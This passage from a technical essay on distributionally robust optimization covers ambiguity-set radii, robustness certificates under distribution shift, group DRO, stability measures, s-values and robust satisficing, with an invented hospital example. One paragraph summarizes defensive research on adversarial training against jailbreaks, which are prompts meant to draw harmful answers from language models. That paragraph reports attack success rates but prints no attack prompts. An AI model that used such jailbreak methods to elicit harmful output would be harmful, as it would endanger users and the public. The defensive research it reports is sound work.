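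Even on familiar tasks, the 95% coverage is an average. In a separate inventory experiment with 25,000 test tasks, overall coverage was 95.5%, but it ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size. The distances are also hard to measure. Guo used a fast approximation to the Wasserstein distance for data with several dimensions, and the approximation was off by 25% on average in the ten cases checked against an exact calculation.

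A radius can also be updated as new data arrive. Over 1,500 time steps with an abrupt change partway, a fixed conformal radius covered the target 59% of the time, and an adaptive one covered it 95% of the time. The adaptive radius needed 123 observations after the change to recover, and a hospital that is about to start using a model doesn't have such observations yet.

As with sampling error, a certificate can hold even if the ball does not contain the target distribution, so the vendor could use a smaller radius. In Guo's simulated investment portfolios, the balls with the smallest radius contained the true distribution in none of 4,000 tasks, but their bounds on expected loss held in all of them. A radius calibrated by checking whether the bound holds applies only to the loss and set of decisions used in the check.

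Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains one network to predict both the centre and the radius for each day's trading in 20 stocks. The radius grew in volatile markets and averaged 24, compared with 35 for the best fixed radius, but returns were slightly lower. The network was trained to cover 90% of days but covered only 75.5% of the test period. Guo attributes the shortfall to a training objective that gives up some coverage for better performance and a smaller radius. This coverage is also weaker than a certificate requires, because Guo counts a day as covered if its returns fall close enough to the forecast, and one day's returns cannot show whether the distribution they came from was inside the ball.

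### Data from the target itself

Sometimes the analyst has inputs from the new setting but no outcomes yet. Weber and colleagues point out that this would be enough to find the distance under covariate shift, because the fixed probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of each outcome given the input drops out of the Hellinger distance:

$$H^2(P,Q) = \tfrac12\iint \pi(y\mid x)\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2\,dy\,dx = \tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2\,dx.$$

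The hospital still has to estimate the distance. It can count complex admissions in the new setting, and if these have doubled and nothing else has changed, the Hellinger distance is 0.10. But patients may also differ in ways that the count leaves out, and such differences can only increase the distance. Counting therefore gives a lower bound, while the certificate requires an upper bound. Inputs alone also cannot reveal a change in $\pi$, such as a new definition of sepsis.

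With outcomes from the target, the analyst can also measure how the forecasts are wrong. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) start from a forecasting model, such as one that predicts how long power cuts will last, and leave it unchanged. For each held-out case, they record the percentile of the forecast where the real outcome fell. These percentiles are spread evenly if the forecasts are right, but if too many are above the 90th, the forecasts underestimate long power cuts. The method then fits the actual spread of the percentiles and uses it to move the ball's centre towards the true distribution and to change the distance measure that defines the ball.

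For outcomes that range over an interval of length $\Delta$, they prove that the corrected ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the radius is

$$\rho = \Delta\left[r_n + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right],$$

where $r_n$ bounds the error in the fitted percentile curve and $m$ is the number of scenarios drawn from the forecast. Suppose power cuts last up to 48 hours, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 10,000. If $r_n$ is 0.05, the radius is 48 × (0.05 + 0.014), or about 3 hours. If more data reduce $r_n$ to 0.01, it is about 1.1 hours.

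This radius shrinks with more data, as on the sampling-error view, but here the data come from the target and the ball has moved to the target. Retraining the forecasting model on the same data does not always let the radius keep shrinking. If no model of the chosen type matches the true distribution, the retrained centre stays some distance from it however much data there is, and the radius must be at least that large.

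Zhou and colleagues choose the radius by trial, aiming for 90% coverage on recent data. They tested their method on an Indianapolis utility's records, using a forecasting model fitted to 2014–2016. From 2017 onward they made monthly decisions, resetting the radius each month from the previous 12 months of data. Their method gave lower and steadier losses than a fixed or a regularly retrained model over most of the period, including for the longest power cuts. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases come from the same population as the future ones, so it would not cover a new kind of storm.

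### Tuning the radius in language-model training

Developers of language models usually have no distance to measure, so they try several radii and keep the one that performs best on validation data. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, choose the radius this way when training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful answers. They alter the model's numerical representation of a harmful prompt to make a harmful reply more likely, then train the model to resist. Where existing methods average the loss over all such attacks, they use the worst case over a KL ball, which gives the most successful attacks exponentially more weight.

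One of the modified methods is a form of preference training, which teaches the model to favour a safe reply over a harmful one. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the change cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44% to 21% with little effect on usefulness. On Zephyr-7B it cut the rate from 23% to 12%, but the model's score on 40 harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

For Mistral-7B, the best radius was about 0.1 nats, and larger values let more attacks succeed. At 0.1 nats, the hardest tenth of the training attacks can receive at most about 26% of the weight in the loss. The radius therefore controls how strongly training concentrates on hard examples, and is not an estimate of how far future attacks will be from the training ones. The KL ball contains only reweightings of attacks already in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method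 does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

### Certificates for image and language models

An analyst with no defensible radius can still compute the certificate at every radius and see where it stops being useful. Weber and colleagues used their Hellinger theorem to do this for large networks. They certified EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (images in ten classes), BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They also certified AUROC for pairs of image classes. AUROC compares two cases at a time and both can shift, so a radius of 0.1 for each class becomes 0.14 for the pair.

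Earlier Wasserstein certificates could not handle networks of this size. On a small artificial problem where both kinds of certificate apply, Sinha and colleagues' Wasserstein certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and it loosened as the network got wider or deeper. The Hellinger certificate hardly depended on the network's size.

The results are curves of certified error against distance, and it is hard to determine where a real shift falls on them. In their main experiments, Weber and colleagues did this only for shifts they had built themselves, such as random changes in the mix of classes and the recoloured digits, for which they could calculate the distance. They did not measure how far ImageNet is from the photographs a deployed classifier would see.

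If the error rate under $P$ is $e$, the theorem's formula for error rates gives a certified error rate of 100% at a radius of $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{e}}$, so the certificate is uninformative from that radius on. The table gives this radius and the radius at which the certified error rate reaches 50%, ignoring sampling error. The last column gives the share of cases that would have to be entirely new, like the recoloured digits, to put $Q$ at the 50% radius.

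| Error rate under $P$ | Radius for 100% | Radius for 50% | Share of new cases at the 50% radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 16% | 0.77 | 0.26 | 13% |

An error rate of 16% is close to that of EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet. If 13% of the images were entirely new and the rest were unchanged, the model's error rate would be at most about 27%, even if it got every new image wrong. The certificate allows 50% because a ball of that radius also contains distributions that concentrate on the familiar images the model already gets wrong.

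## The objection that real shifts do not fill a ball

A ball contains every distribution within its radius, whatever kind of change produces it. Real shifts have particular causes, such as an ageing population or a new definition of a disease. A ball may therefore consist mostly of distributions that never occur, while the distribution that does occur lies outside it.

In the invented hospital, a total variation radius of 0.1 is just enough to cover a doubling of complex admissions. Model A's certificate at that radius is 17.5%, well above the 10% error rate that the doubling would cause. If the patients instead stayed the same but a new definition of sepsis changed the recorded outcome for 12% of them, all of whom A used to get right, the target distribution would be at a distance of 0.12, outside the ball. A's error rate would then be 19.5%, above the certificate.

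Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, similarly object that Wasserstein balls may contain "highly irrelevant distributions", which are very unlikely to have produced the data but can strongly affect the worst-case risk.

### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

The joint probability of inputs and an outcome is the product of $P(X)$, the probability of the inputs, such as a patient's measurements, and $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of the outcome given those inputs. Covariate shift changes only $P(X)$. A change in $P(Y\mid X)$, often called concept shift, means that the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

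In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict from US census records whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. To change the distribution of inputs, they trained a model on mostly young Californians and tested it on mostly older ones. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and they attributed none of the fall to a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

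To change the relation between inputs and outcomes, they trained on California and tested on Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%, and they attributed 89% of the fall to a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. A missing input seems to explain much of the fall, since adding each person's English proficiency to the data raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%. The same addition did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota.

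The method for dividing up the fall comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ when outcomes follow $P(Y\mid X)$, and let $r_Q(x)$ be the same for $Q$. Only inputs that occur in both settings allow a comparison, so the method builds a distribution $S$ over these shared inputs, with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. The rise in risk is then

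$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]}_{\text{outcomes given inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

Suppose complex admissions double and a new definition of sepsis also raises A's error rate on routine patients from 5% to 10%. A's risk rises from 7.5% to 14%. The shared distribution has 13.6% complex patients, so the three terms are 0.9, 4.3 and 1.3 points. The new definition accounts for the 4.3 points, or two-thirds of the rise.

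Liu and colleagues studied 169 pairs of source and target data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of them, changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounted for more than half of the fall. The data were tables about income, house moves, health insurance, road accidents and taxi rides. They expect such changes to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to predict the outcome.

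Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, seem to disagree, since they found no clear link across 15 prediction tasks between the fall in accuracy and their measure of change in $P(Y\mid X)$. But that measure compares a network's activations on inputs from the two settings and never uses the outcomes, so it cannot detect a change in outcomes alone. They did find a correlation of 0.71 between the fall in accuracy and the change in the share of positive outcomes. A shift in either $P(X)$ or $P(Y\mid X)$ can change that share.

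The share of each outcome differs between source and target in all 15 TableShift tasks. The Wasserstein balls of Sinha and colleagues give label changes an infinite transport cost, so every distribution in a ball must have the same outcome shares as the source. All 15 targets therefore lie outside the ball at every radius. Sinha and colleagues designed their method for imperceptible changes to inputs, not for shifts like those in TableShift.

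### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

An f-divergence ball allows outcomes to change, but Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO over such a ball can return the same classifier as ordinary training.

The reason is easiest to see when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. As in the one-in-a-million example, the worst distribution then uses only two multipliers, one for errors and one for correct predictions, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the radius and the model's error rate under $P$. It rises with the error rate under $P$ until it reaches 100%. If the lowest worst-case error rate is below 100%, the model that achieves it also has the lowest ordinary error rate. If even the best model's worst case is 100%, DRO ranks all models equally.

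The hospital's choice between Models A and B shows the effect. The table uses a chi-squared radius of 0.111, which is just enough to cover a doubling of complex admissions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under $P$ | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| Worst case, any reweighting | 16.3% | 17.9% |
| Worst case, only the patient mix changes | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Robust training over the full ball selects Model A, as ordinary training does. It selects Model B only when the analyst restricts the ball to changes in the mix. For the same reason, two finished classifiers with the same error rate under $P$ get the same f-divergence certificate, even if one of them fails mainly on a group of patients that is growing.

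Developers usually train on a smoother substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, DRO with the usual substitutes can return the best classifier for $P$. With limited data and a restricted class of models, they prove that ordinary training with a steeper loss could also reach any solution that DRO reaches, provided the model has a single numerical output, as a two-class classifier can. A steeper loss puts more weight on large errors, which makes training more sensitive to outliers. In practice, DRO can therefore return a different classifier, but not necessarily a more robust one.

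The result does not cover Wasserstein balls, where the worst case also depends on how close safe inputs are to failures. It also does not apply to regression, where developers can use the same loss in training and testing.

Hu and colleagues blame the opponent's freedom to reweight every case separately. Their remedy lets the opponent change only the proportions of groups that the user defines. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5 and computed worst-case error rates for changes in group proportions. By this measure, unrestricted DRO did worse than ordinary training in 9 of 12 comparisons. The restricted version did better than ordinary training in 11 of 12, but usually had a higher ordinary error rate. On the Adult census data, for example, it cut the worst-case error rate from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary one from 15.3% to 18.7%. The test used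 the same groups and radius as the training, so it shows that the method works when the user has anticipated the shift correctly.

### DRO against ordinary training on real shifts

Early benchmarks of real shifts, such as WILDS (2021), mainly covered images and text. For tabular data, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022). They reported that ordinary models built from decision trees performed well across subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness.

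TableShift followed a year later and compared 19 methods. For each method, Gardner and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. Their DRO method used the same type of network as one of the ordinary baselines, so the comparison is fair. On the shifted data, DRO was more accurate on 5 of the 15 tasks, less accurate on 5 and tied on the other 5.

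On average, DRO reached 93.2% of the best method's accuracy on each task, against 96.1% for the ordinary network and 99.4% for CatBoost, a tree-based method. Two tasks account for nearly all the difference between DRO and the ordinary network. On one, predicting high blood pressure, DRO scored 41.6% and the ordinary network 58.3%. A model that always predicts normal blood pressure would also score 41.6%, so DRO had probably learned to do that. Some ties are equally uninformative. On the sepsis task, both networks scored 92.5%, the same as a model that never predicts sepsis.

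Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including five versions of DRO, and also chose the settings by accuracy on held-out source data. The DRO methods were competitive in three of seven main comparisons and did worse in the other four. In two of those three, the shift was mostly a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so the kind of shift alone doesn't explain when DRO fails. The newest version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2025), covers 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Overall, DRO was no better than ordinary methods. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the choice of ball or radius.

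These comparisons don't show whether the ball has the wrong shape or only the wrong size. Accuracy on source data contains no information about the target, so it is a poor basis for choosing the radius. When Liu and colleagues chose the California models' settings using data from Puerto Rico, the DRO methods improved markedly, but so did the tree-based ones. The benchmarks also measure accuracy on particular targets, whereas DRO minimizes the worst case over a ball. They are therefore evidence about how well DRO works as a training method, but not about whether its certificates are valid.

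A few labelled examples from the target may help more than any choice of ball. Zeng, Liu and colleagues studied 7,650 shifts between US states in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). They used a language model to convert each census record into a list of numbers and trained a small network on these lists. On the health insurance task, further training on 32 labelled examples from the target state improved performance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst-affected cases.

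### Naming the groups that may grow

DRO does better when the set of distributions matches the shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies large pretrained models that make predictions about a new table from labelled examples in it. In a simulation where two minority groups made up 10% of the training data, one such model averaged about 66% accuracy across groups but only about 31% on the worst group.

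Their remedy builds on Group DRO, which Sagawa and co-workers introduced in 2020. The set contains every mixture of $G$ groups,

$$\Big\{\sum_{k=1}^G w_k P_k \;:\; w_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k w_k = 1\Big\},$$

and since the risk of a mixture is an average of the groups' risks, the worst case is simply the group with the highest risk. Kim and colleagues did not have the true group labels, so they guessed the groups by clustering the model's internal representations. They then adjusted 0.016% of the model's parameters. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy on the worst group rose substantially, while accuracy averaged over groups remained competitive.

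Group DRO was less successful on TableShift. Gardner and colleagues combined it with three stronger networks on five tasks and found little or no evidence that it reduced the fall in accuracy. Different kinds of shift probably explain this. Kim and colleagues study targets that contain the same groups as the source in different proportions. Many TableShift targets are regions or types of institution absent from the training data, and a new group may not resemble any mixture of the old ones.

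Group DRO has no radius because its set allows any mixture of the groups. For Model A, the certificate is 30%, the error rate at a hospital with only complex patients. The certificate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the groups. Splitting complex patients by diagnosis can raise the highest group error rate but not lower it, and with one patient per group it is 100%. The choice of groups therefore serves much of the radius's purpose. Hu and colleagues' version limits the mixture with a radius, which is why its certificate for Model A is 10%.

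### Letting only some variables change

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a method that lets the analyst choose which variables may change. For example, a hospital might ask what happens if doctors order a blood test less often for the same patients. The analyst picks variables $F$ whose distribution must stay fixed, such as age and medical history, and variables $W$ whose distribution given $F$ may change, here whether a doctor orders the test. The distribution of everything else given $F$ and $W$ also stays fixed. The analyst then chooses what fraction of the data to consider, and the method finds the part of that size with the highest average loss while keeping the distribution of $F$ unchanged.

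Suppose half of all patients in each group get the test. Model A errs on 2% of routine patients with the test and 8% without it, and on 20% of complex patients with it and 40% without. These rates average to the usual 5% and 30%. If the analyst considers the worst half of the data, no situation can become more than twice as common, and the worst-case error rates are

- any reweighting: 2 × 7.5% = 15%
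- only the patient mix and the testing may change: 12.4%
- only the testing may change: 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 40% = 11.2%

The restriction tightens the certificate, but the size of the worst part still plays the same role as a radius. The analyst must also know which variables will change, and the method can only evaluate situations that occur in the data.

Causal models offer another way to restrict the set. Ehyaei and colleagues let only the noise in the causal equations vary within the ball, which excludes combinations of values that the equations make implausible. This also excludes any shift that changes the equations themselves, such as a new rule for diagnosing sepsis. The Puerto Rico example would be difficult for this method too, because the method assumes there are no hidden common causes. English proficiency plausibly affects both a person's occupation and their income, and it is missing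 from the data. Ehyaei and colleagues treat the size of the set separately from its shape, and their radius covers only sampling error.

### One radius or several

*Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) replaces the single radius with several. It assumes that the data consist of independent components and draws a separate Wasserstein ball for each. With ten one-dimensional measurements, each radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $n^{-1/10}$. But if each ball contains its true distribution with 95% probability, all ten do so with a probability of only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For 95% overall, each ball needs a confidence level of about 99.5%. Independence is also a strong assumption for a hospital, since a fever usually raises the heart rate. These radii, too, allow only for sampling error, so the analyst would have to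 add an allowance for shift to each.

Papagoudis and Boskos instead divide the space of situations into regions and limit how much transport can start in each. Suppose Model A's safe routine cases are at distance 1 from a failure and its safe complex cases are at distance 0.1. With a single Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the opponent first moves all the safe complex patients, who make up 7% of admissions, which uses 0.007 of the radius. The remaining 0.003 moves another 0.3% of patients, so the worst-case error rate rises by 7.3 points, from 7.5% to 14.8%. If the analyst instead allows 0.001 for complex patients and 0.009 for routine ones, the error rate can rise by at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points, to 9.4%.

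The total allowance is the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the claim that complex patients will change little. Papagoudis and Boskos fix the regions in advance and choose the radii by simulation, so that the set contains the true distribution often enough across a chosen class of distributions. They leave finite-sample guarantees to later work. An analyst who fixes the ratios between the radii only has to choose one overall size, but must still justify the ratios.

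Dividing the radius is worthwhile when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A hospital can look up how much its share of complex admissions has varied, whereas it has few records from which to estimate a plausible total variation distance between entire patient distributions. But a restricted set gives no protection against kinds of change that the analyst left out. Suppose the hospital wants to certify Model A against both a doubling of complex admissions and a new definition that changes up to 12% of outcomes. With a separate allowance for each, the certificate is 10% + 12% = 22%. A single total variation ball that is sure to contain both needs a radius of 0.22, which gives 29.5%. The certificate is 7.5 points higher because it also covers every other shift of that size, including kinds the analyst did not anticipate.

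## Reporting the smallest harmful shift instead of choosing a radius

A hospital administrator cannot know whether next year's patients will lie within 0.05 nats of this year's, but can probably say that an error rate above 10% would be unacceptable, because the hospital knows the consequences of its past errors. Namkoong and colleagues therefore have the user state the highest tolerable loss instead of a radius. The analyst then computes the smallest shift that would raise the expected loss to that level. They call the size of this shift the system's stability.

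Reporting the smallest harmful shift also lets a vendor compute one stability figure that each hospital can compare with what it knows about its own patients. A certificate at a fixed radius is no use to a hospital that expects a larger shift.

Namkoong and colleagues see a precedent in the debate over smoking. Sceptics in the 1950s suggested that some hidden factor, such as a hormone, might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and co-workers answered that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a factor that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. That seemed unrealistic, and the finding that smoking causes lung cancer held up even though nobody had measured every hidden factor.

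### Computing the nearest harmful distribution

For a limit $y$ no lower than the risk under $P$, stability is

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \ge y\big\}.$$

The KL certificate gives the highest risk at a stated radius, while stability gives the radius at which the highest risk reaches a stated limit. An analyst can read both from the same curve of highest risk against radius.

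The dual takes a few lines. Choose any $t \ge 0$ and let $Q_t$ be the exponential tilt from the KL dual, with weights proportional to $e^{t\ell}$. For any $Q$ at a finite divergence from $P$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_t) + t\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{t\ell}].$$

The first term on the right is never negative. If $Q$ is harmful, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ is at least $y$, so its divergence from $P$ is at least $ty - \log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{t\ell}]$. Choosing the best $t$ gives

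$$I_y(P) = \sup_{t\ge0}\big\{ty - \log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{t\ell}]\big\}.$$

The two sides are equal when some tilt $Q_t$ has a risk of exactly $y$, because that tilt is then the nearest harmful distribution. A badly chosen $t$ still gives a valid lower bound, so it can only make the system look more fragile than it is.

Namkoong and colleagues work this out for a cost that follows an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do. If the mean is 1, then $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{t\ell}] = 1/(1-t)$ for $t$ below 1. To find the smallest shift that doubles the mean, the analyst maximizes $2t + \log(1-t)$. The maximum, at $t = 1/2$, is $1 - \log 2$, or about 0.31 nats. The nearest harmful distribution is also exponential, with a mean of 2.

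Now take the system that fails once in a million cases and set the limit at a failure rate of 1%. The two-multiplier formula gives

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} = 0.0921 - 0.0099 \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

Making this failure 10,000 times as common therefore takes about a quarter of the divergence needed to double the average waiting time. The divergence is small because KL averages the logarithm of the multiplier over $Q$, and the multiplier is close to 1 on 99% of $Q$. If the system failed once in a billion cases instead, its stability would be 0.15 nats, which is less than twice as large even though failures would be a thousand times rarer.

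The choice of distance matters as much when reporting the smallest harmful shift as it does for a certificate. The table compares this rise in failures with a doubling of complex admissions at the invented hospital.

| Distance | Complex admissions double | Failures rise from 1 in a million to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| KL | 0.044 | 0.082 |
| Chi-squared | 0.111 | 100 |

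Under total variation, the rise in failures is a tenth as large as the doubling. Under KL it is about twice as large, and under chi-squared about 900 times as large. An analyst who reports stability doesn't have to choose a radius, but must still choose a distance, and that choice determines whether a catastrophe looks close or remote.

### Ranking systems by their stability

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on a US health survey. They trained three kinds of model on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. They set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times the current one. Only a few core variables, such as employment and years of education, could shift. The distribution of everything else given those variables stayed fixed.

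| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest error rate but was the least stable model, and it remained so for limits from 28% to 50%. Its performance fell substantially on data from later years, while that of the other two models held steady. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a lot over time.

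So stability identified the weak model when accuracy did not, but it was less informative about the other two. Logistic regression's lead over the random forest in stability was more than three times the random forest's lead over LightGBM, yet logistic regression and the random forest performed about equally in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

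They also compared ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A neural network had a slightly lower average cost than a simple priority rule (1,869 against 1,904), but the rule was slightly more stable (0.236 nats against 0.225). The rule was clearly more robust under five simulated changes in how fast jobs arrived or were served. This result is more encouraging, although the researchers chose the changes themselves.

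Models' rankings can reverse depending on what is allowed to change. Suppose the invented hospital sets its limit at 10%. If only the patient mix can shift, Model A reaches the limit when 20% of admissions are complex, and Model B reaches it when one-third are (8 + 6*s* = 10).

| Permitted shift | Stability of Model A | Stability of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any reweighting | 0.0041 nats | 0.0012 nats |
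| Only the patient mix | 0.044 nats | 0.20 nats |

A looks more than three times as stable as B when any reweighting is permitted, because its error rate starts lower, but B is more than four times as stable as A when only the mix can change. If the hospital's limit were only 8.8%, A would be more stable even under changes in the mix.

### Large losses are the hardest to estimate

The calculations so far assume that the analyst knows $P$. With only a sample, stability becomes harder to estimate as the limit rises. Namkoong and colleagues prove this for costs whose distribution has a tail like that of a gamma distribution, with shape $\alpha$ between ½ and 1 and rate $\sigma$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable error shrinks like

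$$n^{-\min\{1/2,\;\alpha/(\sigma y)\}}.$$

A gamma-distributed cost with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$ has a mean of 0.8. If the limit is twice the mean, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times the data. If the limit is ten times the mean, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes 1,024 times the data. The error shrinks more slowly because a high limit requires a steep tilt, which puts most of the weight on the largest costs, and the sample contains few of those. No estimator avoids this problem. If the analyst doesn't know how quickly the tail falls off, the error may shrink only like $1/\log n$, so halving it means going from 1,000 records to a million.

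When failures are yes/no, the estimate can greatly overstate stability. The one-in-a-million system will probably show no failures in 10,000 test cases, which makes its estimated stability infinite, while its true stability for a 1% failure limit is 0.08 nats.

Like a KL certificate, stability leaves out anything impossible under $P$. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out, for example, that an emergency department's records cannot contain some events that occur in an intensive care unit. Namkoong and colleagues think the restriction matters little in practice because they apply the measure to costs, and a cost distribution can have a long, continuous range. A new disease could then be at a finite distance if its costs fall within the old range. But measuring that distance requires costs from the new setting, and anyone who has those can average them directly.

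### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical findings, such as that a treatment helps. They ask how small a shift would bring the estimated effect $\theta$ to zero, and convert the answer to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sup_Q\big\{e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)} : \theta(Q) = 0\big\}.$$

A value near 1 means a tiny shift could reverse the finding. When the effect is a mean, $s$ is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tZ}]$ over all $t$, which is the exponential form of the dual above. A divergence of 0.31 nats corresponds to $s = 0.74$, and 0.082 nats to $s = 0.92$.

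They demonstrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets from 1973 that look very different on a graph but have the same regression slope, 0.5, and the same p-value, 0.002. The datasets' s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The second dataset follows a curve that rises and then falls, so a shift towards larger input values can reduce the slope to zero. In the first, a general shift can reduce the slope to zero, but a shift in the input alone cannot.

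The s-value can miss a finding's dependence on a single point, as the fourth dataset shows. Ten of its eleven points share one input value, and the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. Reweighting these points can't change the slope's sign, so the s-value is 0, the most stable score possible, even though one new observation could overturn the finding.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking. For those who want a cutoff, they suggest treating an s-value above 0.6, which corresponds to a shift of less than about 0.51 nats, as a sign of instability. They base this on experience, and add that the threshold should generally depend on the shift expected between settings. Choosing a radius requires the same judgement. A more practical use is to find which variable a conclusion is sensitive to, collect summary statistics on that variable in the new setting, and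 correct the estimate.

### Bounding how fast the loss grows

Stability gives the point at which the loss reaches the limit but says nothing about what happens beyond it. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, limit the rate of growth instead. The user sets an acceptable loss $\tau$, and the method looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)] \le \tau + k\,D(Q,P) \quad\text{for every } Q.$$

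The constant $k$ is called the fragility. In practice, $P$ is the sample, and $\tau$ is commonly set some percentage above the lowest average loss any model achieves on it. For the Wasserstein distance, *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) proves that the smallest achievable $k$ is at most the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

For the invented hospital, the distance is the change in the share of complex patients, and $\tau$ is 10%. The condition is hardest to meet when every patient is complex, at a distance of 0.9. There Model A errs on 30% of patients and Model B on 14%, so their fragilities are 20/0.9 = 22.2 and 4/0.9 = 4.4 percentage points per unit of distance. The method therefore picks B, and the hospital doesn't have to specify how far the mix will move. If the hospital set $\tau$ at 8%, it would have to pick A, because B's error rate is already 8.6%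 with the current patient mix.

The robust satisficing guarantee holds at every distance, whereas a single certificate covers only its own ball. This matters less for a finished model, because the certificate can be computed at every radius. For A, that gives a bound of 7.5% plus 25 points per unit of distance. The robust satisficing bound is 10% plus 22.2 points per unit, which is higher until the two meet at a distance of 0.9. Robust satisficing is more useful for choosing between models.

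*On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (Yan, Zhou and Guo, 2024) develops a version that uses KL divergence and shows that the condition then reduces to $k\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/k}] \le \tau$. For the one-in-a-million system with $\tau$ at 1%, the smallest $k$ is about 0.085, so the failure rate is at most 1% plus 8.5 points per nat of KL divergence. At 1 nat the bound is 9.5%, about the same as the exact KL certificate. Another version assigns separate fragilities to changes in group proportions and to changes within groups. The user has to choose how to weight them, which again means deciding which kind of change to worry about.

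In experiments by Li, Xu and Zhan, the results of robust satisficing were less sensitive to the tolerance $\tau$ than those of DRO were to the radius, so $\tau$ can be chosen less precisely. Choosing a tolerance can still amount to choosing a radius, however. The paper cites a 2025 result by Wang and co-workers that, for a class of convex problems with a Wasserstein distance, the user can match $\tau$ to a radius so that both methods return the same solution. Li and colleagues also observe that either number is hard to set in a principled way without information about the shift.

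One way to bring in such information is to compare the fragility with past errors. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) measures distance by how far outcomes deviate from a forecast and calibrates that distance on data. A decision's fragility then gives a bound on the probability of missing the target. Like Guo's conformal radius, this guarantee relies on future cases resembling the calibration cases.

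### The dispute over info-gap theory

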